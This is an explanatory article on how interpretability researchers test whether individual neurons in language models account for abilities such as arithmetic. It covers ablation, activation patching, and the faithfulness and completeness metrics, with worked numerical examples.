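# Single-neuron explanations of language models and how much performance they account for

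## What a neuron is and how researchers test its role

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Researchers studying how such a network makes its predictions often look for concept-specific neurons, which respond to one property a person can name, such as a language, a sentiment, or a range of numbers. Researchers need separate measurements to determine how much of the model's performance depends on such a neuron, even when it seems to explain an ability.

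In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, answers prompts such as "226 - 68 =". Neuron 12439 in layer 24 is highly active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and its activity raises the model's scores for answers in that range. The answer to the example is 158, so the neuron fires and raises the score of the correct answer.

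This neuron's label can be accurate, and the neuron can matter, even if other parts of the model do most of the subtraction. Suppose the neuron did only what its label describes and fired when the answer was between 150 and 180. If both operands run from 0 to 300 and negative results are excluded, only about 9 percent of subtractions have an answer in that range, and the neuron would be inactive on the rest. When it did fire, it would raise the scores of all 31 candidate answers together, without separating 158 from 157. Other parts of the model would have to cover the remaining ranges and determine the last digit.

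### From tokens to logits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or numbers. Llama-3-8B has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so "226 - 68 =" is four tokens long and the answer is a single token. This is convenient for research because the model produces the whole answer in one prediction, at the position of the equals sign.

At each token position, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that starts out as a representation of the token. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each made of an attention block followed by an MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer). Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result to it rather than overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream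 and describe it as a communication channel, because the blocks exchange information only through it.

An attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and whose basic function is to move information from one token position to another. In Llama-3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues identified one head that copies the first operand to the equals sign, one that copies the operator and one that copies the second operand. An MLP block works on one position at a time, so the neuron for 150 to 180 can respond to 226 and 68 only because attention heads have already brought both numbers to its position.

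After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix to get one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one.

### The MLP block as a sum over neurons

Write $x$ for the vector that enters an MLP block. Leaving out constant terms, the block's output is

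$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_n h_n(x)\, v_n$$

where $n$ runs over the neurons in the block. The number $h_n(x)$ is the neuron's activation, which changes with the input. The vector $v_n$ is its output vector, which training fixes once and for all. The activation sets how much of the output vector the block adds to the residual stream. A neuron, in this sense, is one coordinate of the hidden layer inside the block. (Some authors also use the word for coordinates of the residual stream, which are a different thing.) There are a great many of them: Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, counted between 229,376 and 350,208 in models of roughly two to four billion parameters, against at most 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks.

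The formula for a neuron's activation depends on the design of the block. In the older design, used in models such as GPT-J and Pythia, it is $h_n(x) = \sigma(k_n \cdot x)$. The dot product measures how far $x$ points in the direction of the neuron's input vector $k_n$, and the nonlinearity $\sigma$ lets large positive values through and maps negative ones to zero or close to it. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed the interpretation that most later work uses, in which $k_n$ is a key that matches some pattern in the input and $v_n$ is a value that represents the tokens likely to follow that pattern.

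Llama-3-8B uses gated neurons. Each has two input vectors, $g_n$ and $u_n$, and its activation is $h_n(x) = \sigma(g_n \cdot x)\,(u_n \cdot x)$. The key-value reading still applies, but Gerstner and Schütze (2025) describe a complication in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. If the gate is open and $u_n \cdot x$ is strongly negative, the activation is strongly negative and the block subtracts the output vector. The same neuron can therefore promote a group of tokens in one context and suppress it in another, so a description of when the neuron fires also needs to give the sign of its activation.

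Adding $h_n v_n$ to the residual stream changes the logit of token $w$ by $h_n\,(e_w \cdot v_n)$, where $e_w$ is the row of the final matrix that belongs to $w$. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) splits this product into a static score for each token, $e_w \cdot v_n$, and a coefficient, $h_n$, that scales all the scores for a given input. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a neuron that adds 0.5 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180 multiplies the odds of 158 against 200 by about 1.65 and leaves the odds of 158 against 159 unchanged.

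This calculation covers only the direct route to the output, and it leaves out a rescaling step before the final matrix. Later blocks also take in what a neuron adds and may build on it or cancel it. The direct route is the only one for a neuron in the last layer, but it is one of many for a neuron in layer 24 of Llama-3-8B.

### Why researchers pick neurons

A vector can be written in infinitely many coordinate systems, so researchers need a reason to study the particular coordinates called neurons. Elhage and colleagues argued that the MLP block's nonlinearity acts on each of these coordinates separately, so they can't be freely rotated. In the residual stream, by contrast, the architecture doesn't single out any axes, because the model behaves the same if the stream and every matrix that reads from it or adds to it are rotated to match.

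A two-dimensional example shows why the choice of axes affects what the block computes. The simplest common nonlinearity replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If (1, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Elhage and colleagues call the axes on which the nonlinearity acts a privileged basis, and they expected training to align meaningful properties with them.

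The contrast is less sharp in trained models than in theory. Anthropic's *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* reports that residual-stream coordinates carry more information than random directions, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched individual coordinates across 12 language models and found an average correlation of 0.27, which fell to 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is tiny, but it appeared in every pair of models they tested.

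For MLP neurons the practical benefit is larger. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that make a verb agree with its subject. They searched both among the activations $h_n$ and among the coordinates of the block's output, each of which sums contributions from all the neurons. The subsets of activations were about 100 times smaller. However, a privileged basis encourages readable neurons but doesn't guarantee them. Elhage and colleagues found it hard to form any hypothesis about most of the MLP neurons they examined.

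### What excites a neuron and what it promotes

Researchers usually start by running many inputs through the model and recording the neuron's activation. Arithmetic suits this method unusually well because a researcher can try every pair of operands and plot the activations as a heat map. The neuron for 150 to 180 appears as a diagonal band. Such a plot shows when the neuron is active, but not whether its activity has any effect. It also covers only the inputs tested, and a neuron with a clear pattern on subtractions may respond to something unrelated in ordinary prose.

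Researchers can also examine a neuron's output vector, which requires no inputs. They compute $e_w \cdot v_n$ for every token and look at the tokens with the highest scores. Geva and colleagues had graduate students inspect the top 30 tokens for a sample of output vectors from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The students could tie 37 percent of those tokens to some concept, compared with 16 percent for random vectors, which shows how readily people find themes in a word list. A neuron can still contribute to the model's computation when its list is unreadable. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that respond to a single operand and whose output vectors often seem to encode information for later layers instead of answers.

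The two views can disagree. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that labels generated automatically from activating inputs alone failed to capture how a unit affected the model's output. Labels based on both inputs and promoted tokens did best. The two views agree for the subtraction neuron, so its label is better supported than most. Neither view measures how much the model's answers depend on that neuron.

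### Ablation, patching and scaling

To measure dependence, researchers change the activation and watch the output. Ablation puts some neutral value in its place, and three are in common use:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, so that the block adds nothing of that neuron's output vector.
- Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a collection of inputs.
- Resample ablation sets it to the value the neuron took on a different input, and researchers average the effect over many such draws.

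Setting the neuron to zero is simple, but zero may be a value it rarely takes, in which case the damage comes partly from the unusual value. The other two methods keep the model closer to its normal range. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that they also remove less, because they erase only information that varies across the chosen inputs. If every input is a subtraction, for example, whatever the neuron contributes to subtractions in general remains.

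The choice of replacement value matters more in some experiments than in others. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), zero and mean ablation gave almost identical patterns of damage in five of seven models, whose average activations were close to zero. In GPT-2, where the averages often differ from zero, the correlation was only 0.54. The discrepancy was bigger in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) when the researchers kept only a set of components and replaced everything else. The model's prediction then survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros, 5 percent with means and 3 percent with resampled values. When they instead removed that set, the three replacements agreed to within seven points. A claim that some neurons are "enough" for a task is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what replaced the rest.

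Activation patching is more targeted, because the researcher chooses the input that supplies the replacement activation. For example, the researcher runs the model on "21 + 17 =" and stores the neuron's activation, then runs it on "226 - 68 =" with the neuron's activation replaced by the stored value. If the probability of 158 falls, or that of 38 rises, the neuron carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. This method can't detect information the prompts share, such as that a number should come next.

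Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying activations from a prompt the model gets right into one it gets wrong, to see which ones restore the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the first direction roughly tests whether a component is necessary, and the second whether it is sufficient. They imagine a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination into a high logit for "Prize". If researchers give the model random words and patch in that one neuron's activation from the correct prompt, the model predicts "Prize" again. The neuron passes the sufficiency test even though it would be useless without the head, because the patched activation already reflects the head's output. The same effect can help any late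 neuron pass the test, including the arithmetic neurons in the second half of Llama-3-8B.

Finally, researchers can multiply an activation by a chosen factor, which is a form of steering. Arora and colleagues did this to one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 50 questions of the type "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", with factors from 0 to 2. They could flip the model's top answer from the capital to the state in more than half of the questions by changing only this activation. This is strong evidence that one neuron can matter a lot, but weaker evidence about the whole ability. The neuron handles only the step from state to capital, and the Dallas question alone involved 257 neurons with high estimated influence.

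### One neuron, one kind of neuron, a small set of neurons

"Neurons explain subtraction" can mean at least three things: that one neuron does, such as number 12439 in layer 24; that one kind of neuron does, such as all those that respond to a range of results, each covering its own interval; or that some small set does, whatever mixture of kinds it contains. If a single neuron sufficed, the other two claims would follow trivially. Those two claims imply neither the first nor each other, because a kind may have thousands of members and a small set may have no common theme.

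The test depends on whether the claim is about a single neuron, a kind of neuron, or a small set. To test a single neuron, researchers ablate it alone. To test a kind, they ablate every neuron that fits the description and check whether the loss in performance occurs on the prompts the description picks out. A small set is usually a proposed circuit, a subset of a model's components that supposedly performs a task. Researchers score a circuit on how much performance remains when only the circuit is left intact (faithfulness) and how much is lost when they ablate it (completeness).

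Claims about sets of neurons have the most support so far, but they need careful wording. Arora and colleagues reached near-perfect scores on subject-verb agreement with about 200 neurons. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found neurons in Llama-3-8B that take part in the same calculation whether it appears as symbols, Python code or a word problem. When the model failed in one format, copying in these neurons' activations from a format where it had succeeded corrected more than 97 percent of the addition and subtraction errors. But those activations came from a run in which the model had already computed the answer, as in the Nobel example. And when Naganna and colleagues tested how well a circuit works by itself, they left every attention head and all the layers before the sixteenth untouched, so the circuit is "small" only as a share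 of the late MLP blocks.

The set of neurons found for one prompt can also differ from the set found for a whole task. Li and Subramani extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, taking the top 10 percent of neurons each time, and then kept the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples. These neurons made up only about 4 percent of a typical example's circuit, but on most of the tasks ablating them did more damage than ablating an equal number of random neurons.

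## What it means for a neuron to account for performance

The usual argument that a neuron explains an ability has five premises:

1. The neuron responds to concept C.
2. C describes most of what the neuron does.
3. The model uses the neuron in the task.
4. Ablating the neuron reveals its full contribution.
5. That contribution is a large share of the model's performance.

Each premise needs its own evidence, because any of them can be false even if the ones before it are true.

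A claim about a kind of neuron requires every neuron of that kind to meet the first two premises, but a claim about a small set of neurons requires neither. For example, the roughly 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement account for the model's performance on that task whether or not anyone can label them.

### What would falsify each premise

The first premise fails if the neuron doesn't fire on many inputs where C is present, or fires on many where it is absent. For the subtraction neuron, a researcher would look for problems with a result of 160 that don't activate it. Nikankin and colleagues found some arithmetic heuristic neurons that don't fire on all the prompts their label covers, which they call low recall.

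A neuron can respond reliably to C and still do much else, which would make the second premise false. Testing this requires inputs from outside the task and a decision about how loose a match is acceptable. Nikankin and colleagues compared the prompts that activated a neuron most with the prompts a heuristic covers, and assigned the label if the overlap exceeded 0.6. A neuron could therefore receive the label even if a good part of its activity fell outside it. All the prompts were arithmetic, so the comparison did not test what the neuron does on other inputs.

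The third premise is false if the model's output stays the same however researchers change the neuron's activation within its normal range, but a single ablation that leaves the output unchanged isn't enough to show this.

The fourth premise can fail in two directions. Ablation understates a neuron's contribution if other components do the same job or compensate for the loss. It overstates the contribution if later layers are sensitive to any disturbance at that point, whatever the neuron was computing. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, found both problems in image classifiers. They replaced a block's output with its average, which shifts the running sum by some vector, and then repeated the test with that vector's coordinates shuffled. The shuffled vector has the same length but no relation to what the block computed. In the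 smallest MambaVision model, the two versions did almost the same damage, with a difference in accuracy, averaged over blocks, of between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. In another model, DeiT-Small, the real ablation was worse by up to 4.2 points, so the test can detect lost content. Yet removing all the MambaVision blocks of one type together did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single removals combined, so the single removals had also greatly understated the blocks' contribution. These tests ablated whole blocks in vision models, but the same control could be applied to a neuron by adding a vector of the same length as the one removed, pointing in some other direction.

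The fifth premise is false if the model still answers nearly every question without the neuron. Testing this premise requires a scale for measuring "share", and most of the difficulties below come from the choice of scale.

### Information encoded and information used

Before causal tests on individual neurons became common, researchers often relied on probes, small classifiers that predict a property such as tense or gender from a model's activations. If a probe did well using only a few neurons, researchers assumed those neurons were the important ones for that property.

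Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found two flaws in judging neurons by a probe's accuracy. The accuracy depends on the quality of the classifier as well as the quality of the chosen neurons, and in some cases a strong probe with a deliberately bad choice of neurons beat a weaker probe with its own best choice. The larger flaw is that a probe detects information encoded in the activations, which the model may never use.

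They worked mainly with a multilingual version of BERT, an early language model from Google. Their "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of a word's representation between layers, not MLP neurons. They ranked these coordinates in three ways. Two rankings came from probes, and the third compared average activations, for example between past-tense and present-tense words. They then changed the top-ranked coordinates and checked which word the model predicted. They wanted it to predict the right word in the wrong form, such as "slept" for "sleeps".

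The ranking that did best in the probe test with small sets of coordinates did worse than the others in most of these interventions. The simple comparison of averages usually did worse in the probe test but was the best at finding coordinates that changed the model's output. Antverg and Belinkov concluded that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses, but the two aren't the same.

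The results of their experiment also depended heavily on the intervention. For grammatical gender in Spanish, setting the top 50 coordinates of one layer to zero caused errors on 1 percent of words, and none of these errors was the intended change of gender. Shifting the same coordinates toward their average for the other gender caused errors on 49 percent. A researcher who had only tried setting them to zero would have concluded that the model ignored them. The shift was large, up to eight times the normal difference between the genders for the top-ranked coordinate, so it shows that the model can respond to these coordinates but not how heavily it usually relies on them. The model gave the right word with the wrong gender on only 37 percent of words. The remaining errors suggest that the coordinates also carried other information, which is a problem for the second premise.

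### Necessity and sufficiency

A set of neurons is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when researchers ablate only that set. The set is sufficient if the behaviour persists when they ablate everything else. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither property implies the other.

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) found neurons that could change a probe's output even though its accuracy barely depended on them. The researchers trained the probe to tell human from machine-written text and selected the most useful of 9,216 neurons. Copying in these neurons' activations from another text changed the probe's classification of human texts 10 to 16 times as often as copying in those of random neurons. But replacing 53 to 92 selected neurons with their averages lowered accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points, and replacing random neurons lowered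 it by up to 0.06. The remaining neurons held thousands of redundant traces of the same information. These tests measured what the probe uses, and BERT itself might use the neurons differently.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe three ways components can combine. In an AND gate, the next component needs all its inputs. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, the inputs' contributions sum. They sorted connections in GPT-2 small into these three types and then removed one or two at a time. For AND gates, removing a second connection made little further difference. For OR gates, removing only one did little. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. ADDER gates also contributed the most to the output.

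### Worked example A: ten equal neurons

Neurons that write directly to the logits add to them, so a simple sum is a good model of many cases. Suppose ten neurons each add 0.5 to the logit of the correct answer, which gets nothing from other sources, and removing one neuron doesn't change the activity of the rest. The correct answer then has a logit of 5. If a rival answer has a logit of 3, the correct answer leads by 2.

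| Neurons left | Logit of correct answer | Lead over rival | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.0 | correct |
| 9 | 4.5 | 1.5 | correct |
| 7 | 3.5 | 0.5 | correct |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0 | tie |
| 5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | wrong |
| 1 | 0.5 | −2.5 | wrong |

Suppose ten neurons together are the whole reason a model's answer is right, but removing any one of them doesn't change the answer. A test based on accuracy then gives each neuron a contribution of zero, for a total of zero, even though removing five of them makes the answer wrong. No single neuron is necessary for the right answer, and none is sufficient, because the answer is also wrong when only one is kept.

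Accuracy can also exaggerate a neuron's contribution. If a researcher removes the neurons one after another, the fourth removal produces a tie and the fifth makes the answer wrong, even though the fifth neuron adds the same 0.5 as each of the others. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about both errors and recommend continuous measures for exploring a model. If these two answers are the only candidates, removing one neuron lowers the probability of the correct one from 88 to 82 percent but leaves accuracy unchanged.

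Any seven of the ten neurons are both necessary and sufficient for the correct answer. There are 120 ways to choose seven, so a researcher who finds one such set can't conclude that it is the only one.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) identifies six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, spread over six layers, that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". It measures changes in the model's predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing all six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the top prediction changed from "essential" to "crucial". Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged,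 and so did removing any one of the six vowel-promoting neurons. Shilov and colleagues call this pattern "redundant voting".

The opposite test kept the six neurons, along with four that are important on a large share of all prompts, and ablated the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those six layers. The median divergence was only 0.053. No single neuron explains this behaviour, but there is good evidence that a small set does. These neurons are sufficient only within the MLP blocks of those six layers, because the test left the attention heads and all other MLP blocks intact.

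### Faithfulness and completeness

To put a number on sufficiency, researchers choose a performance measure $m$ and compare three versions of the model. Write $m(C)$ for the score when they ablate everything outside the circuit $C$, $m(\text{full})$ for the score of the intact model, and $m(\text{none})$ for the score when they ablate everything. Faithfulness is

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{none})}$$

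Completeness is the same fraction with the circuit itself ablated and the rest of the model kept:

$$\text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{m(\text{full without } C) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{none})}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is confusing, since a lower number means a more complete circuit.

In the ten-neuron example, let $m$ be the lead over the rival. Then $m(\text{full})$ is 2, $m(\text{none})$ is −3, and each neuron has a faithfulness of 0.5/5 = 0.1. Seven neurons together have a faithfulness of 0.7 and a completeness of 0.3. When contributions are additive, faithfulness and completeness always sum to 1, so completeness gives no extra information.

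For the other gates, a circuit can score well on faithfulness and badly on completeness, or the reverse. If two identical paths feed an OR gate and the circuit contains only one of them, its faithfulness is a perfect 1. Its completeness is also 1, the worst value, because the other path takes over when researchers ablate the circuit. If the circuit contains only one of the two inputs to an AND gate, both scores are 0. Its faithfulness is the worst possible because that input can't activate the gate alone, and its completeness is perfect because the gate can't activate without that input. A researcher who reports only one of the scores can therefore miss half of a mechanism.

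Both terms come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The paper measured performance as the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The full model averaged 3.56, and a circuit of 26 attention heads scored 0.46 less, or 87 percent of the full model's average.

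Wang and colleagues used a stricter version of completeness than the fraction above. It requires the circuit and the full model to perform similarly when the same components are removed from both, for every possible choice of components within the circuit. There are far too many choices to test them all, so they sampled some. Random choices revealed no problem, but a search for the worst case found removals after which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. The single ablation that many later studies use takes much less computation, but it can't find failures of this sort.

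Neither fraction has to stay between 0 and 1. Some components make the correct answer less likely, and a circuit that leaves them out can outperform the intact model. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a circuit of 79 attention heads kept about 60 percent of the model's margin, and an enlarged circuit of 189 heads did better than the whole model. A score below zero means that the circuit does worse than a model with everything ablated. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a value of −0.85 for one GPT-2 circuit on the same type of sentence researchers had used to find it. Faithfulness values like these make little sense as "the percentage explained".

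### Worked example B: a high score and a wrong answer

The formula works with any performance measure, and the choice of measure can affect the result more than the circuit does. Nikankin and colleagues divided the logit of the correct answer by the highest logit of any token, which gives 1 whenever the model's top answer is correct.

Suppose that a circuit running alone gives the correct answer a logit of 19 and some other answer a logit of 20, and that the ratio with everything ablated is 0.6. The circuit's ratio is 19/20 = 0.95, and its faithfulness is

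$$F = \frac{0.95 - 0.6}{1 - 0.6} = 0.875$$

The circuit still gives the wrong answer. A gap of one logit makes the wrong answer about 2.7 times as probable as the right one. If every prompt gave this result, the circuit would have a faithfulness of 0.875 and an accuracy of zero.

The same thing can happen at higher scores. With these numbers, a faithfulness of 0.96 corresponds to a logit of 19.68 against 20, which is still a wrong answer. An average of 0.96 could also come from a circuit that is right on nine prompts in ten and scores 0.6 on the tenth. Nikankin and colleagues write that their arithmetic circuit "accounts for 96% of the entire model's performance". This figure is an average faithfulness on this ratio, so it need not mean 96 percent of accuracy. The circuit's accuracy may well be high, but measuring it requires counting correct answers.

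A ratio of logits has a further weakness: logits have no natural zero. Suppose the all-ablated ratio of 0.6 came from logits of 6 and 10, and the other ratio, 0.95, from logits of 19 and 20. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but the ratios become 16/20 and 29/30, and the faithfulness falls from 0.875 to 0.83.

Differences between logits avoid this problem. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) uses the logit difference between the correct answer and a chosen wrong one in the same formula. In the example, the correct answer's logit is 1 below the wrong one's in the circuit. If it is 2 above in the full model and 4 below in the fully ablated model, the circuit scores (−1 + 4)/(2 + 4) = 0.5. The same wrong answer thus scores 0.875 on the ratio, 0.5 on the difference and 0 on accuracy. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures. They trust logit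 differences most when the measures disagree, and they consider accuracy well suited to confirming a finished circuit.

Faithfulness can rank circuits in the wrong order. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested this on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known mechanisms. On one task, faithfulness misranked 4.5 percent of pairs of candidate circuits under resample ablation, 9.9 percent under mean ablation and 18.2 percent under zero ablation. In some cases a candidate scored higher than the known mechanism while reproducing much less of the model's behaviour.

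### What else moves the number

Many studies test circuits only on prompts that the full model answers correctly, as Nikankin and colleagues did to reduce noise, so the percentages they report apply only to those prompts. If a model solves 80 percent of problems and a circuit reproduces 96 percent of those successes, the result covers about 77 percent of all problems and none of the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) instead compares the circuit's answer with the model's own answer, right or wrong. If the model answers 157 to "226 - 68 =", a circuit that gives the correct answer, 158, counts as failing to match the model.

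Scores can also be high because researchers never ablate some components. In *Failure by Interference* (2025), a circuit with a single attention head has a faithfulness of 0.96 on one bracket-closing task in GPT-2 small. But the circuit also contains all of the model's MLP blocks, so the score doesn't mean that one head does the task alone. Wang and colleagues' 26 heads also worked alongside intact MLP blocks, and the model couldn't do the task once the researchers removed every MLP block after the first.

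Studies of neurons usually exempt the attention heads and the early layers from ablation. The effect on the score depends on whether the baseline, $m(\text{none})$, ablates them. If it does, the score credits the circuit with their contribution. If it leaves them running, the score measures only the share the circuit recovers of the performance added by the tested neurons, and that added performance may be a small part of the ability.

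The score also depends on the kind of ablation and on seemingly minor details of the method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* retested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had scored at 87 percent. When the researchers ablated individual connections instead of whole components, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100 percent. Ablating with resampled values gave lower scores than ablating with averages. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

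The order of averaging matters because a prompt on which the full model's logit difference is close to zero can produce an extreme percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the differences before dividing gives 2/2.05, or 98 percent. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 1,000 percent, which average to 538 percent.

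Some results depend on a threshold for what counts as explained. Shilov and colleagues counted a group of neurons as necessary on a prompt if removing it caused a KL divergence of at least 0.7, and as sufficient within its layers if keeping it held the divergence to 0.2 or less. By that standard, small groups explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 percent of prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3 percent.

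Removing enough neurons of any kind will hurt a model, so the damage from an ablation means little without a comparison. The usual control is to ablate an equal number of random neurons. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), disabling 5,228 neurons linked to grammar, 1.1 percent of the total, changed the word class of the next predicted word in 41.2 percent of cases. Disabling the same number of random neurons in each layer changed it in about 3.6 percent.

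Li and Subramani include this control in their definition of necessity. They take the accuracy after a random ablation, subtract the accuracy after ablating the circuit, and divide by the accuracy of the intact model. If a model scores 90 percent intact, 85 percent with random neurons ablated and 40 percent with the circuit ablated, the circuit's necessity is (85 − 40)/90 = 0.5.

Comparing a set of neurons with random neurons is a fairly weak test, because a set can be important to the model in general without being specific to the task. Li and Subramani therefore also ablated the circuits of other tasks. When circuits were made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, one of their two methods found circuits that were barely task-specific: removing a task's own circuit hurt performance only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons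 were much more specific to their tasks.

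## Arithmetic neurons and the share of accuracy they carry

Researchers have run most of these tests on neurons that take part in arithmetic. When they ablate every neuron with a given label in Llama-3-8B, the model still solves about two thirds of the problems the label covers, but it solves almost none when they ablate 320 neurons chosen for their effect on addition. Both results fit the same account of how the model calculates, though they support different claims about neurons.

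### Ten neurons for a one-digit sum

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, looked for the neurons involved in solving simple sums such as "3+5=". They used Llama-7B, an earlier Meta model that writes its answers digit by digit. Disabling one attention head in layer 17 cut the model's accuracy on one-digit addition by 46.5 percent. They then searched for the neurons whose contribution to the right answer shrank most when that head was disabled.

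For "3+5=", the top neuron was number 3696 in layer 28. Its output vector promotes "8", "eight", "VIII" and the French and German words for eight. With the head in place, the neuron raised the log-probability of "8" by 0.82, multiplying its probability by about 2.3. Two other neurons with "eight" among their top tokens, in layers 25 and 19, added 0.31 and 0.20. A single neuron can therefore make a large difference to the probability of the correct answer in a one-digit sum, where there are few plausible answers.

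Yu and Ananiadou next picked the most important neurons for each one-digit addition and subtraction separately. They either ablated those neurons or kept them and ablated all the other MLP neurons in layers 17 to 31.

| Neurons picked per problem | Fall in accuracy when ablated | Fall in accuracy when only these remain in layers 17–31 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68.4% | 38.2% |
| 20 | 86.8% | 18.4% |
| 30 | 89.5% | 13.2% |
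| 50 | 96.0% | 7.8% |
| 99 | 100% | 3.9% |

Those layers hold about 165,000 neurons, yet 99 of them were enough, and often ten were. But the ten neurons differ between problems such as "3+5=" and "2+4=", and finding them required knowing the model's answer in advance. The set that covers all one-digit arithmetic must be larger, and it depends on earlier layers, where the computation is more spread out. When Yu and Ananiadou ablated 1,953 neurons related to numbers or operations in the first 16 layers, accuracy fell by 53.9 percent, compared with 2.6 percent for the same number of random neurons. Extending the set to 10,426 neurons increased the drop only to 68.4 percent.

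The late neurons also affect one another. Ablating just the lowest of the top 99 reduced the activations of the important neurons by 15.8 percent on average, so part of that neuron's contribution reaches the answer through neurons above it.

### From whole MLP blocks to 200 neurons per layer

Nikankin and colleagues studied a harder problem, in which the model has to choose among up to a thousand answers in a single step. They tested Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each prompt contained only two numbers, an operator and an equals sign. For each of the four operators, they used 100 correctly answered prompts to find the circuit and another 100 to evaluate it.

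Restricting the prompts to correct answers makes little difference for Llama-3-8B, which solves 97 percent of the additions, 96 percent of the subtractions, 92 percent of the divisions and 84 percent of the multiplications. But Pythia-6.9B solves only 4 percent of the subtractions, so a circuit found on the ones it gets right describes how the model produces its rare correct answers.

To rank components, they patched in activations from a prompt with a different answer and measured the effect as

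$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{q(r')}{p(r')} + \frac{p(r)}{q(r)}\right) - 1$$

where $r$ is the original answer, $r'$ is the other prompt's answer, and $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities before and after patching. The effect is zero if patching changes neither probability. Because the formula uses ratios, very small probabilities can dominate the result. Suppose that patching one neuron lowers the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises that of 38 from 0.001 to 0.003. The ratio is 1.5 for 158 and 3 for 38, so the effect is 1.25, and most of it comes from 38, although that answer is still very unlikely. A high score shows that the neuron carries information about the calculation, but it doesn't show how many answers would change without it. (When Nikankin and colleagues computed the effect from logits instead, the most important components stayed the same.)

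The reported faithfulness of 0.96 is for a circuit made of a few attention heads and all the MLP blocks. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20 and reached only 0.90. These scores are not evidence about individual neurons, because the circuit includes every MLP neuron.

Nikankin and colleagues trained linear probes to read the answer from the residual stream and found that the probes worked well only at the last position, from layer 16 onward. They therefore patched each neuron in the second half of the model and ranked the neurons by effect. Then they kept the top 200 in each of those layers and replaced the others' activations with their averages. The circuit still had high faithfulness with about 1.5 percent of the neurons in each of these layers, a total of 3,200 per operator. In the first MLP block, about 1 percent of the neurons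 was also enough.

This is good evidence that a small fraction of the neurons in the late layers can perform those layers' part of the computation. But the fraction is small because the model is large, and few people would call a list of 3,200 neurons a short explanation.

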